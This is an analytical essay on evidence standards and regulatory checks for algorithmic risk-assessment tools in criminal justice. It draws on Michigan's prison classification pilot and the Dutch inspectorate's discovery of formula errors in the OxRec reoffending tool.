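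The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, made a similar distinction in its 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. It concluded that courts should not detain anyone on a score alone, but that using scores to release more people automatically might be reasonable, given how many people the United States locks up. That asymmetry is sensible, but automatic release can harm victims, so the file still has to report how many people the tool failed to flag who went on to have the predicted outcome.

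In some cases a deployer should not use a tool at all:

- The law does not allow the decision to depend on what somebody may do in future, or legislators have never considered the question.
- So many outcomes are missing that the predictive value could lie on either side of the deployer's threshold, and no practical study would narrow the range.
- The projected predictive value at the local base rate is below the threshold, and recalibration does not help.
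- The deployer has no response to a high score that changes the outcome.
- The supplier won't keep the same version available until the outcomes are known.

### What a small agency can do

A county that releases 300 people a year, of whom 20% reoffend within a year, would need about 1,540 people for an interval of 0.90 to 1.10. That would take about five years of releases and another year of follow-up, so the oldest results would expire before the newest arrived.

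Eight such counties together release 2,400 people a year, so they would have enough cases in about eight months and results less than two years after starting. Overprediction in one county could cancel out underprediction in another when the results are pooled, so each county should also calculate its own ratio. With 300 people, the interval is about 0.80 to 1.25, so a county would detect only a large error.

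While they wait, the counties can run the tool silently. They can also score old cases to rule out a bad tool early, if the records contain every item the tool uses. Planning such a study need not take much work, because *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) rearranges the standard formula to let an analyst directly calculate the sample size needed to estimate the AUC with a given precision.

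A third option is provisional use in which the score can only help the person scored. For example, a county might use low scores to end weekly phone calls early, but not use high scores to add any. It should set a date when provisional use ends unless the evidence file is complete. Some people released from supervision will reoffend, so the county should count those cases from the start.

### Michigan's prison pilot

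On 29 October 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections announced a new system for assigning its roughly 32,000 prisoners to four security levels. According to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the department expected the system to predict prisoners' future violence about 30% more accurately. The department has developed it since 2025 with Recidiviz, a technology non-profit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. A pilot was to begin on 1 December in selected men's prisons before the department considered wider use.

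The announcement did not explain the 30%, as Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, pointed out. The figure could mean very different things. Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 prisoners become violent within a year, that the old system has an AUC of 0.60, and that the department places the 2,000 prisoners with the highest scores at the higher levels. If scores follow a bell curve, the results would be:

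| Meaning of "30% better" | Violent prisoners among the 2,000 | Others among the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, for comparison | 93 | 1,907 |
| The AUC's lead over guessing grows by 30%, to 0.63 | 105 | 1,895 |
| The system finds 30% more of the violent prisoners | 121 | 1,879 |
| The AUC itself rises by 30%, to 0.78 | 175 | 1,825 |

The AUC of 0.60 is invented because the department has not published one for either system. The 3% base rate is more realistic. CBS News reported 355 assaults on Michigan prison staff and 527 on prisoners in 2025, or about 2.8 for every 100 prisoners. Some people commit several assaults and others are never caught, so the true share of violent prisoners could be lower or higher. At a 3% base rate, more than nine in ten of the people placed at the higher levels would not have been violent, even on the most generous reading of the 30%.

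Knutsson's *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (2026) describes the system as a rules-based algorithm and reports Recidiviz's statement that it doesn't use AI to classify prisoners. A rules-based tool is easier to test, because anyone with the rules can recompute a score, but this isn't evidence that the scores are right. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) confirms that the pilot started on 1 December. It describes the 30% as a goal for reducing the risk of violence, which is different from predicting violence 30% better. The department could make better predictions and still not prevent any violence if it did nothing useful with them.

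Measured against the ten items, the announcement and these reports contain the following:

| Item | What is public |
|---|---|
| Use and threshold | The use, but not the cut-offs between levels or the reasons for them |
| Outcome and its errors | "Future violence", with no definition or follow-up period |
| Independent local validation | None, though the pilot could produce one |
| Calibration, overall and by group | Nothing |
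| Predictive value | Nothing, though the assault counts give a rough base rate |
| Comparison with current practice and a simple rule | A gain of about 30%, with no calculation and no simple rule |
| Check of the installed software | Nothing |
| Plan for staff | Nothing on whether staff can override a level |
| Monitoring and stopping rules | A pilot before any wider use, with no end date or pass mark |
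| Expiry date | None |

The department may hold more data than it has published. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification*, a page about its general product, describes software that records every override and the reasons for it. Recidiviz also offers to evaluate whether an agency's scores predict violence. If Michigan's version works the same way, the department will have useful data on how staff use the scores. But an evaluation by Recidiviz would not be independent, because the company helped build the system.

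The pilot belongs at least in the middle row of the stakes table. A prisoner's level determines how freely he can move, and it may determine whether he can take vocational training or a college course. It may also affect when he is released. Hakim Crampton of the campaign group Citizens for Prison Reform told Daily Press of a man who was refused parole because the prison system listed him as a gang member. A review found he had left the gang years before, and he then joined a programme and was released. The gang list is separate from the new scores, but a parole board could also count a high security level against a prisoner. If Michigan's board does so, the department needs evidence from a trial.

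To show that the tool is calibrated to within about 10%, the department would have to follow about 12,430 prisoners for a year, nearly two fifths of all those it holds. It hasn't said how many the pilot covers. With 5,000, the interval would be about 0.85 to 1.17. The department could get the rest by scoring prisoners in the other men's prisons without acting on the scores, which would also show what happens to people who weren't moved because of them. It would need to test the tool separately on women.

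The new system also updates a prisoner's classification with real-time data, so if a fight raises his score, an analyst must not count that fight as an outcome the score predicted. Restrictions at the higher levels may prevent some violence, so the department should compare prisoners with the same score at different levels before concluding that a high score was a false alarm.

The Michigan Department of Corrections could now publish the most important missing item, the calculation behind the 30%. It must have one, since it says it used historical data to build the tool. A page stating the measure, the old and new results and the number of prisoners would answer most of the immediate questions. Lack of time is a weak excuse, because the department's efforts to improve classification go back to its 2023 strategic plan, according to its *Safe Prisons Initiative*.

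### Earlier checklists

The Partnership on AI's report sets out ten minimum requirements for criminal justice tools, several of which correspond to items in the file. The training data must measure the intended variables, a tool must not merge distinct predictions such as flight and rearrest into one score, and the jurisdiction must monitor the tool once it is in use. The Partnership told VentureBeat that no tool then available met all ten. Arnold Ventures, which studies and implements pretrial tools, nevertheless agreed with the list within days in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). Agreeing was easy because the requirements set no sample size or deadline and carry no penalty for courts that ignore them.

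The Partnership also calls for three things the file does not require, which are designs and training data open to outside research, an uncertainty estimate for each prediction, and a comparison with other reforms as well as with current practice. Most validation work lacks the comparison with other reforms. The Partnership's members widely considered it the right standard, because another reform might achieve the same aim more cheaply or without the same threat to civil rights. For example, reminders alone improve attendance at court, so a county that wants fewer missed hearings should test them before it buys a score. For uses in the last row of the stakes table, the file should therefore compare the algorithm with at least one such alternative as well as with current practice. Uncertainty estimates for individuals are a lower priority because they depend so much on the choice of model.

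Medicine has two more detailed checklists. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, such as where the data came from and how they handled missing values. PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people who judge such studies, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Courts and welfare agencies could use both with little change, and a deployer's local validation should follow TRIPOD+AI.

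TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI don't replace the evidence file. A study can report every TRIPOD+AI item in full and show that the tool barely beats guessing. PROBAST+AI can identify a biased study, but a sound study of Swedish prisoners doesn't show how many of an English probation service's flags will be wrong. Both concern research on models, so a deployer could satisfy them and still install the wrong formula or keep using the tool for ten years without checking it again.

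### Objections

Cost is the most practical objection. Someone has to link scores to later arrests or hospital records, double-score a sample of cases and pay an outside evaluator. This expense is hardest on small agencies, and it could also favour large vendors, who can spread it over many customers. Pooling helps with both problems if the agencies own the pool and any developer can submit a tool to it. If an agency can't afford to check whether a score works for its own people and uses it anyway, it exposes them to harm from its mistakes.

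A better objection is that testing causes delay, while judges and officials go on making untested decisions. If a good tool would have spared 50 people a year from needless detention, a two-year wait means 100 people are needlessly detained. That harm is real, but an untested tool could as easily add to needless detention, as the PSA's recommendations would have done in Dane County. Provisional use and old records reduce the delay, and a trial lets half of the cases benefit early if the tool works. Comparing the tool with current practice also tests human decisions, which may lead an agency to correct them without any tool.

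A third group of critics would expect deployers to game any numeric pass mark, and they would be right about a universal one. A court that needed an AUC of 0.70 could add easy cases to its test until it reached that score, and one that needed a certain predictive value could lengthen the follow-up period. A universal pass mark also ignores context, such as how common the outcome is. The Bureau of Justice Assistance gives the example of a guide to buying corn seed whose picks grow half the time. That is very good if only a tenth of all seeds grow, even though it sounds no better than a coin toss.

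For this reason the file has few fixed numbers, and the deployer sets most of its limits before seeing the results. This allows a different abuse, because a deployer could declare that it accepts 50 false alarms for each true case. For detention, legislators should set the maximum, because how many harmless people a state may lock up to stop one offence is a political question. A legislature that refuses to name a number should not let a vendor's software determine it.

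The opposite objection is that the file would make bad uses look respectable. An agency that has completed the ten items can point to them when criticized, as Wisconsin's courts can point to the warnings printed in their reports. The Partnership could not agree on whether any improvement would justify detaining someone on a score without an individual hearing. It also cites a statement by 115 civil rights and technology groups that a judge should order pretrial detention only after a hearing on the evidence.

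A complete file can't resolve that objection and should never count as permission. A person facing detention still needs a prompt hearing at which they can dispute the score. But requiring the file can change what happens when evidence is missing. In Wisconsin, a judge can keep using a score that comes with a warning about missing evidence. Under this proposal, the judge couldn't use the score until somebody had done the missing study.

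## How a regulator can check the evidence

Deployers write their own evidence files, so someone else has to check whether the files are accurate. In 2025 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate checked the risk tools used by the country's probation service and found that the service had run one of them, OxRec, with the wrong formulas since 2018.

### What the inspectors found in the code

Three organisations run probation in the Netherlands and advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and offenders. Their officers had to complete OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, for everyone they assessed. They did so more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software put the predicted risk into the officer's report as a percentage and a category. For any reoffending within two years, a risk below 30% counted as low and 50% or more as high. For violent reoffending, the limits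 were 10% and 30%.

The inspectorate had never investigated algorithms before. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), describes how staff listed the service's seven algorithms and examined the four that predict reoffending. For OxRec, they read the source code, the design documents and the version history, which records changes to the code. They compared these with the formulas in the published studies and found three faults, all dating from 2018:

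- The software used the formula for detained people on people who had not been detained, and the other way round. This made the predicted risk too low for the first group and too high for the second.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as not detained.
- In the formula for general reoffending, its weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

The first two faults cancelled out for one group. If a man had spent three months in jail, the software wrongly classed him as not detained, but the swap then gave him the formula for detained people, which was the right one. Repairing only the swap would give him the wrong formula. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament that the service had repaired the swap in autumn 2025, but did not say whether it had also repaired the second fault. Officers kept using OxRec until February 2026.

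The error in the drug weight mattered less. In a formula of this type, it lowers a 50% risk to about 48%, which is still enough to move someone from high to medium risk.

The inspectors also found that the service defined 11 of the 13 predictors differently than the developers had. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted voluntary work and caring for children.

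Two more of the original predictors had become constants. The service left out migration background to avoid discriminating, so the software gave everybody 30.75% of its weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The software also treated everybody as having no severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch validation data did not record it. Filling in a constant is normal when researchers calculate the risk of a whole population, but it produces errors for individuals, and somebody with psychosis got a predicted risk that was too low. The inspectorate's remedy was to re-estimate all the weights without the missing predictors.

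### Why the 21% is an estimate

The inspectors measured these errors on a dataset they built from every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million, rather than on real cases. For each combination, they calculated the risk with the correct Dutch formulas and again with the service's version, then compared the resulting categories. The comparison covered the software faults and the two constants, but not the changed definitions.

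| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Risk underestimated at all | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The inspectorate describes no adjustment for how common each combination is, so an estimate that about 9,200 people a year got the wrong category (21% of 43,500) would be unreliable. Without an adjustment, half of the combinations describe a woman, and half describe somebody with a severe mental illness, which is far from the real mix of people on probation.

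The error rate can depend heavily on how common each combination is among real clients. Suppose, for example, that the service's version gives the wrong category for 40% of the combinations with a severe mental illness and 5% of those without. If both kinds count equally, the error rate is 22.5%. If only 3% of real clients have such an illness, it is about 6%. The service's actual error rate could also be higher than 21% if clients mostly have combinations for which errors were common.

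The direction of the errors among real clients is also uncertain. The software underestimated risk in three quarters of the combinations of answers. But three of the four possible answers to OxRec's question about time in detention are for six months or more, so three quarters of the combinations describe people detained for at least that long. If most real clients had spent little or no time in detention, the software may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it.

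The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gave a higher figure, with the risk wrong in approximately a quarter of the recommendations. That could be the share of combinations of answers with at least one wrong category, since 21% and 6% would give a total of about 27% if the two kinds of error rarely overlap. Either way, the figure describes combinations of answers, not recommendations.

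The inspectorate noted that the service could have refitted OxRec using the data it had collected since 2018. Running the same data through the correct formulas would have shown how many people got the wrong category because of the swap and the drug weight. Only the effect of severe mental illness would have remained unknown, because officers had no way to enter it.

### The developer's reply and the pause

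Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed the findings in an email to NL Times, which published *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). Fazel wrote that the errors arose in the probation service's own software, without the original developers' involvement, and that no more than 3% of comparable people have a severe mental illness. Fazel's team had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent.

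That simulation may be closer to the real population, but an average can hide large errors. In the inspectorate's own results, estimates of general risk are off by about 5 percentage points on average, but by only about 2 if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Fazel also objected to the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because researchers had adapted it to the Netherlands. But they had only recalibrated it, so the predictors' relative weights still come from the Swedish data.

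The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Its director, Jessica Westerik, called the findings "very confrontational", according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Officers kept advising on reoffending risk, with a check by a second colleague replacing the tool. The ministry promised a complete check of the software before any restart and expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. By early December the service had apparently not restarted the tool.

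*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the state secretary for justice, shows that the inspectorate told the service and the ministry about its first findings in mid-2025. Van Bruggen, the state secretary, wrote that pausing earlier would not have been responsible because the service first had to agree new ways of working. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 more times in those seven months, although the swap was gone for the last part of that period.

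Van Bruggen also answered that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed an officer's advice, let alone a sentence. In a second exchange, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), Coenradie asked whether the tool had demonstrably led to anybody being punished too harshly, and Van Bruggen answered that no such case was known. This is weak reassurance, because nobody can find such a case without being able to reconstruct the advice.

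### Test cases with known answers

A few invented people would have exposed the swap in 2018. The check has four steps:

1. The regulator takes the published formula and calculates the risk for one invented person by hand or in a spreadsheet.
2. It changes one answer at a time and calculates the risk again. Because OxRec adds up weights, each change isolates one of them. About two dozen cases would cover nearly every answer.
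3. It does the same for each kind of person who gets a different formula, here detained and non-detained people.
4. Somebody enters all the cases into the system that staff really use, and compares the results.

The software shows whole percentages, so rounding would hide the wrong drug weight at a risk of 5%, while at 50% the error changes the result by 2 points. A tester who tried only people with short detentions would have found the right risk, because two faults cancelled out for them. The tester also needs to repeat all the cases after every repair, or a partial repair like the one described above could pass. The expected answers have to come from the published study. Programmers often check that later versions reproduce the software's current output, and such a test would have preserved the swap.

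Test cases can't show whether the formula suits the population or whether officers answer the questions as the developers intended. The inspectorate found that the probation service had too few software tests to catch the fault. It found no coding errors in Static-99R and two companion tools for sexual offences, but the software doesn't calculate the combined score that the manuals require when officers use more than one of these tools.

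### Recomputing the results from raw data

A deployer's validation report usually contains totals and an AUC. To check them, a regulator should start from the log of every score the software produced, not the analyst's cleaned file.

Suppose a report covers 2,000 people. The tool predicted that 300 of them would reoffend, and 300 did. The service's log lists 2,300 people scored in that period. The analyst had dropped 300 because their names did not exactly match the court records. The tool had predicted 45 reoffenders among them, and better matching finds that 75 reoffended. Including them raises the observed-to-expected ratio from 1 to 1.09 (375/345).

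The regulator can also recalculate each score from the recorded answers, which would have found both the swap and the wrong drug weight in real cases. Recalculating doesn't correct errors in the records, so if an officer ticked the wrong box or the police never caught the offender, the regulator's result will be wrong in the same way as the deployer's.

### Linking scores to later convictions

Deployers often don't know what happened to the people they scored. The Dutch probation service told the inspectorate that its officers often don't learn whether someone reoffended, and gave this as a reason for having the tool. A regulator with access to national court records can link those records to the scores.

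The result has to be separate for each group. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that almost half of former Dutch prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or supervision. Suppose the rates are 48% and 34%, there are 1,000 people in each group, and the swap simply exchanges the average predictions:

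| | Predicted | Reoffended | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former prisoners | 340 | 480 | 1.41 |
| Others | 480 | 340 | 0.71 |
| Everybody | 820 | 820 | 1.00 |

The real errors were probably smaller, but the pattern would be the same. An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would have approved the tool.

According to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, the WODC, measures national reoffending every two years. The latest measurement, as of September 2026, covers 2012 to 2022, so a regulator that relied on it would learn nothing about the people the service had scored in the past three years. The regulator could check sooner if it linked one deployer's scores every few months to the court records used for that measurement.

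### Held-back data, registered plans and silent running

A regulator can also keep test data that developers never see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face-recognition software this way. Developers send in their software, and the institute runs it on photographs it doesn't share, so they can't adjust the software to the test. A national regulator could collect old cases with known outcomes from many probation services and run every tool on them.

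Such a test would reveal overfitting and choices by developers that flatter their tools, and it would compare competing tools on the same people. It would not have found the swap, because the fault was in the probation service's own copy of OxRec. Nor can it replace local validation, because the rate of reoffending depends on where the test takes place, unlike whether two photographs show the same person. The test data also lose value if developers can try repeatedly. In a test with 100 outcomes at a base rate of 15%, chance alone moves an AUC of 0.70 by about 0.03. A developer that submitted 20 equally good versions and advertised the best could gain up to 0.06, though less if the versions were similar. The regulator should therefore limit the number of attempts and publish them all. For a language model, it must also run the model on its own computers, since sending the cases to the supplier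 would reveal them.

A deployer that runs its own study can register an analysis plan, which sets the outcome, follow-up period, exclusions, groups and acceptable limits before anybody sees the outcome data. Without a plan, an analyst could try many analyses and report only the successes. If a tool is worthless and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false success, 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one. A plan doesn't help if the analyst has already looked at old records, so the regulator could withhold the outcomes until it receives the plan. The Dutch service has promised to write an evaluation protocol for its risk tools, and could file it this way before restarting OxRec.

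Silent running means scoring people without showing staff the results. If the deployer sends the scores to the regulator every month, before the outcomes are known, nobody can adjust them afterwards. This catches leakage and faults in the live software. The pause of OxRec is a good opportunity to do this, because the service could also count how often officers' unaided judgement matches the tool. In 2023 and 2024, officers agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, but they saw its result immediately before entering their own, so nobody knows how many would have agreed without seeing it.

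None of these checks replaces a trial of how the tool affects decisions. The Dutch government's economic policy bureau, the CPB, likewise advises evaluating the algorithm, the human decisions and the interventions together, according to Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026).

### What a public register can show

The Dutch government keeps a public list of the algorithms its agencies use. The Algorithm Register's entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* explains the tool's purpose, its 13 questions and the cutoffs between its risk categories, and gives a contact email address. A lawyer could learn from it that a client's score of 49% is one point below the "high" category.

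The 15 December 2025 version of the register entry listed the tool as "in use" and did not mention the faults that the inspectorate had reported in July. It described the choice of weights as scientific, although the software had used a wrong weight for years. The field for an impact assessment was empty. The probation service wrote the entry itself, which explains most of these problems. A more useful register would have a section that only the regulator can edit, with the date and result of the regulator's last check and any unresolved faults.

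A register also omits any algorithm that an agency doesn't enter. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 the algorithm was still in use and still not in the register. In May 2025, the national audit office warned that staff who look for abuse could read the notes of colleagues who help the parents.

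Here is how each check would have dealt with three of the OxRec faults:

| Check | Swapped formulas | Wrong drug weight | Changed definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Found at once | Found, if the invented risk is high enough | Missed |
| Recomputing from raw data | Found, if it includes the scores | Found, if it includes the scores | Missed |
| Linked outcomes, by group | Found after two years | Probably missed | Visible as worse predictions, without the cause |
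| Held-back data | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Registered plan | Missed | Missed | Found only if the plan lists the definitions |
| Silent running | Found when outcomes arrive | Probably missed | Visible as worse predictions, without the cause |
| Public register | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The inspectors found the changed definitions by reading the supplement to the developers' 2019 validation study, which had been publicly available for six years.

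### How long monitoring takes to raise an alarm

Once a tool is in use, a regulator can compare the number of outcomes with the number the tool predicted. Suppose 200 people a month score below a probation service's threshold and therefore get no extra help. The tool predicts that 30 of them will reoffend. Chance moves the monthly count by about 5 in either direction, since the standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.15 × 0.85.

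Now the true number rises to 40 a month. One month with 40 reoffenders isn't enough to act on, because a stable tool would produce a count that high about one month in thirty. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the total is more than three standard deviations above the expected number:

| Months of completed follow-up | Expected total | Alarm above | Average total after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
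| 1 | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 81 | 80 |
| 3 | 90 | 116 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 150 | 160 |

The total exceeds the limit about two times in three after three months of completed follow-up, and four times in five after four months. If the tool were stable, the total would exceed the limit at three months in only about one in 800 checks.

Requiring completed follow-up delays detection. If the outcome is reoffending within two years and the rise starts in January 2027, the service will not know the outcomes for the first three months of cases until the end of March 2029. By then it will have scored 5,400 people with a tool that no longer works as expected.

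Tracking a shorter outcome, such as reoffending within six months, can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose 12 of the 30 expected reoffenders normally reoffend within six months, and that number rises in proportion to 16. Because the counts are smaller, the service needs seven months of cases to pass the limit, but it gets its alarm at the end of January 2028, fourteen months earlier than with the two-year outcome. The service would then have to check whether the two-year predictions are also wrong, since people may be reoffending sooner without more of them reoffending overall.

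### Warning signs that don't need outcomes

Some warning signs appear within weeks. If a tool normally rates 50 of 200 people as high risk and one month it rates 70, the increase is more than three standard deviations and needs an explanation, such as a new kind of client or a software update. A sudden rise in blank answers or in unemployed people also needs explaining. Deployers can also track how often staff depart from the tool's rating. With more than 3,600 OxRec assessments a month, chance would move the 78% agreement rate by less than one point, so a fall to 75% would be obvious.

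All of these signals detect change, so they would miss faults like OxRec's, which were there from the first day. A regulator therefore has to compare the score distribution in the first month with that in the validation study, separately for each group. A high agreement rate doesn't show that the tool works either, since officers agreed with the faulty version of OxRec for years. A training podcast had told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that they might adjust their judgement when the score was one or two points from the next category, but in the inspectorate's simulation the general risk was wrong by about five points on average.

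Outside criticism can also give early warning of a problem. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that one of OxRec's predictors, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could lead to ethnic profiling. The service and the responsible minister rejected this without testing it. Five years later, the inspectorate found that the service had done nothing to measure or reduce possible discrimination. The service defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 points on average. Such a small effect is a good reason to drop the score, because the Dutch human rights institute accepts such predictors only if, among other conditions, they make the tool substantially better. The government has since said that the service will remove predictors only if they discriminate without justification. A regulator should ask every deployer for its log of outside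 complaints and the evidence behind each rejection.

### Independence, skills and access

The inspectorate is part of the justice ministry, which is also responsible for the probation service. Its report was severe anyway, but it was published late. The ministry and the service knew the first findings in mid-2025, and the final report was ready in December. Defendants and their lawyers could not learn of the faults until February 2026, although the scores were in the defendants' reports all that time. A deployer needs some notice to correct errors and prepare repairs, so a regulator could allow four weeks and then publish on a date it has chosen itself.

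The skills needed depend on the tool. For OxRec, a programmer and a statistician could do the central work, because the formula is public and short, and an ordinary computer can test all 2.9 million input combinations. They would also need someone who knows how officers work, since the fact that volunteering counts as a job cannot be learned from the code. A language model has no list of possible inputs to run through, so checking it requires repeated runs on many real files and costs more.

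The inspection took ten months, partly because it also covered privacy, discrimination, training and management. A regulator can't inspect every deployer this way. If it oversees 200 deployers and inspects 20 a year at random, each deployer has a 59% chance of going five years without an inspection. The regulator would do better to send test cases to all 200 every year and fully inspect only a few, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or high stakes.

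Trade secrecy didn't hinder the inspectors, because the developers had published OxRec. If the formula had been secret, as COMPAS's is, the inspectors would have needed the supplier's permission or a legal power to read the code. A regulator can protect a supplier's legitimate interests by reading the code under a duty of confidentiality. A regulator that can't get the code can still enter cases and study the results, but it may miss a fault that affects only rare combinations of inputs, and it can't tell whether an odd result comes from the formula or the software. The supplier's secrecy should then count against the tool. A deployer that can't show a regulator how the tool calculates a score shouldn't use it to detain anybody.

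Deployers also have reasons to cheat. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and a supplier could likewise show inspectors a different version of its tool from the one in use. The regulator should therefore submit test cases to the live system without warning, make them look like ordinary cases and change them every year. A deployer could also improve its monitoring figures by reclassifying outcomes or leaving out difficult cases, so the regulator needs its own access to the court records.

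### What a regulator should be able to do about a fault

The inspectorate advised the service to repair the faults as soon as possible, or to suspend OxRec temporarily if it couldn't do so quickly, and asked for a progress report every six months. It said it had not studied the effects of a suspension, which the service had warned would be very harmful to its work. The service did pause the tool, but only after seven months. The benefits agency is still using its algorithm a year and a half after the audit office criticised it, so advice and publicity don't work on every agency.

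The following powers are a proposal based on these cases. A regulator should be able to order a deployer to stop using a score, immediately if the fault can affect detention. For a missing date in a register, a deadline for correction is enough. Fines make sense for a private supplier or employer, but they have less effect on a probation service, which would pay them out of public money. For public bodies, losing the tool is the stronger sanction.

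A regulator can credibly threaten to suspend a tool only if the deployer can manage without it. The Dutch service needed months to prepare new working arrangements, and then replaced OxRec with a check by a second colleague. Every deployer should write and practise a fallback procedure before it starts using a score, so that it can stop using the score within days. The regulator can test this by asking the deployer to work without the scores for a week.

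An order to repair should also cover the people already affected. The regulator could require the deployer to recalculate the old scores, count the people placed in the wrong category, and write to anyone still in detention or under supervision whose category was too high. Those people could then ask for a new decision. For OxRec, this would replace a simulated percentage with an actual count of people, some of whom might still benefit.
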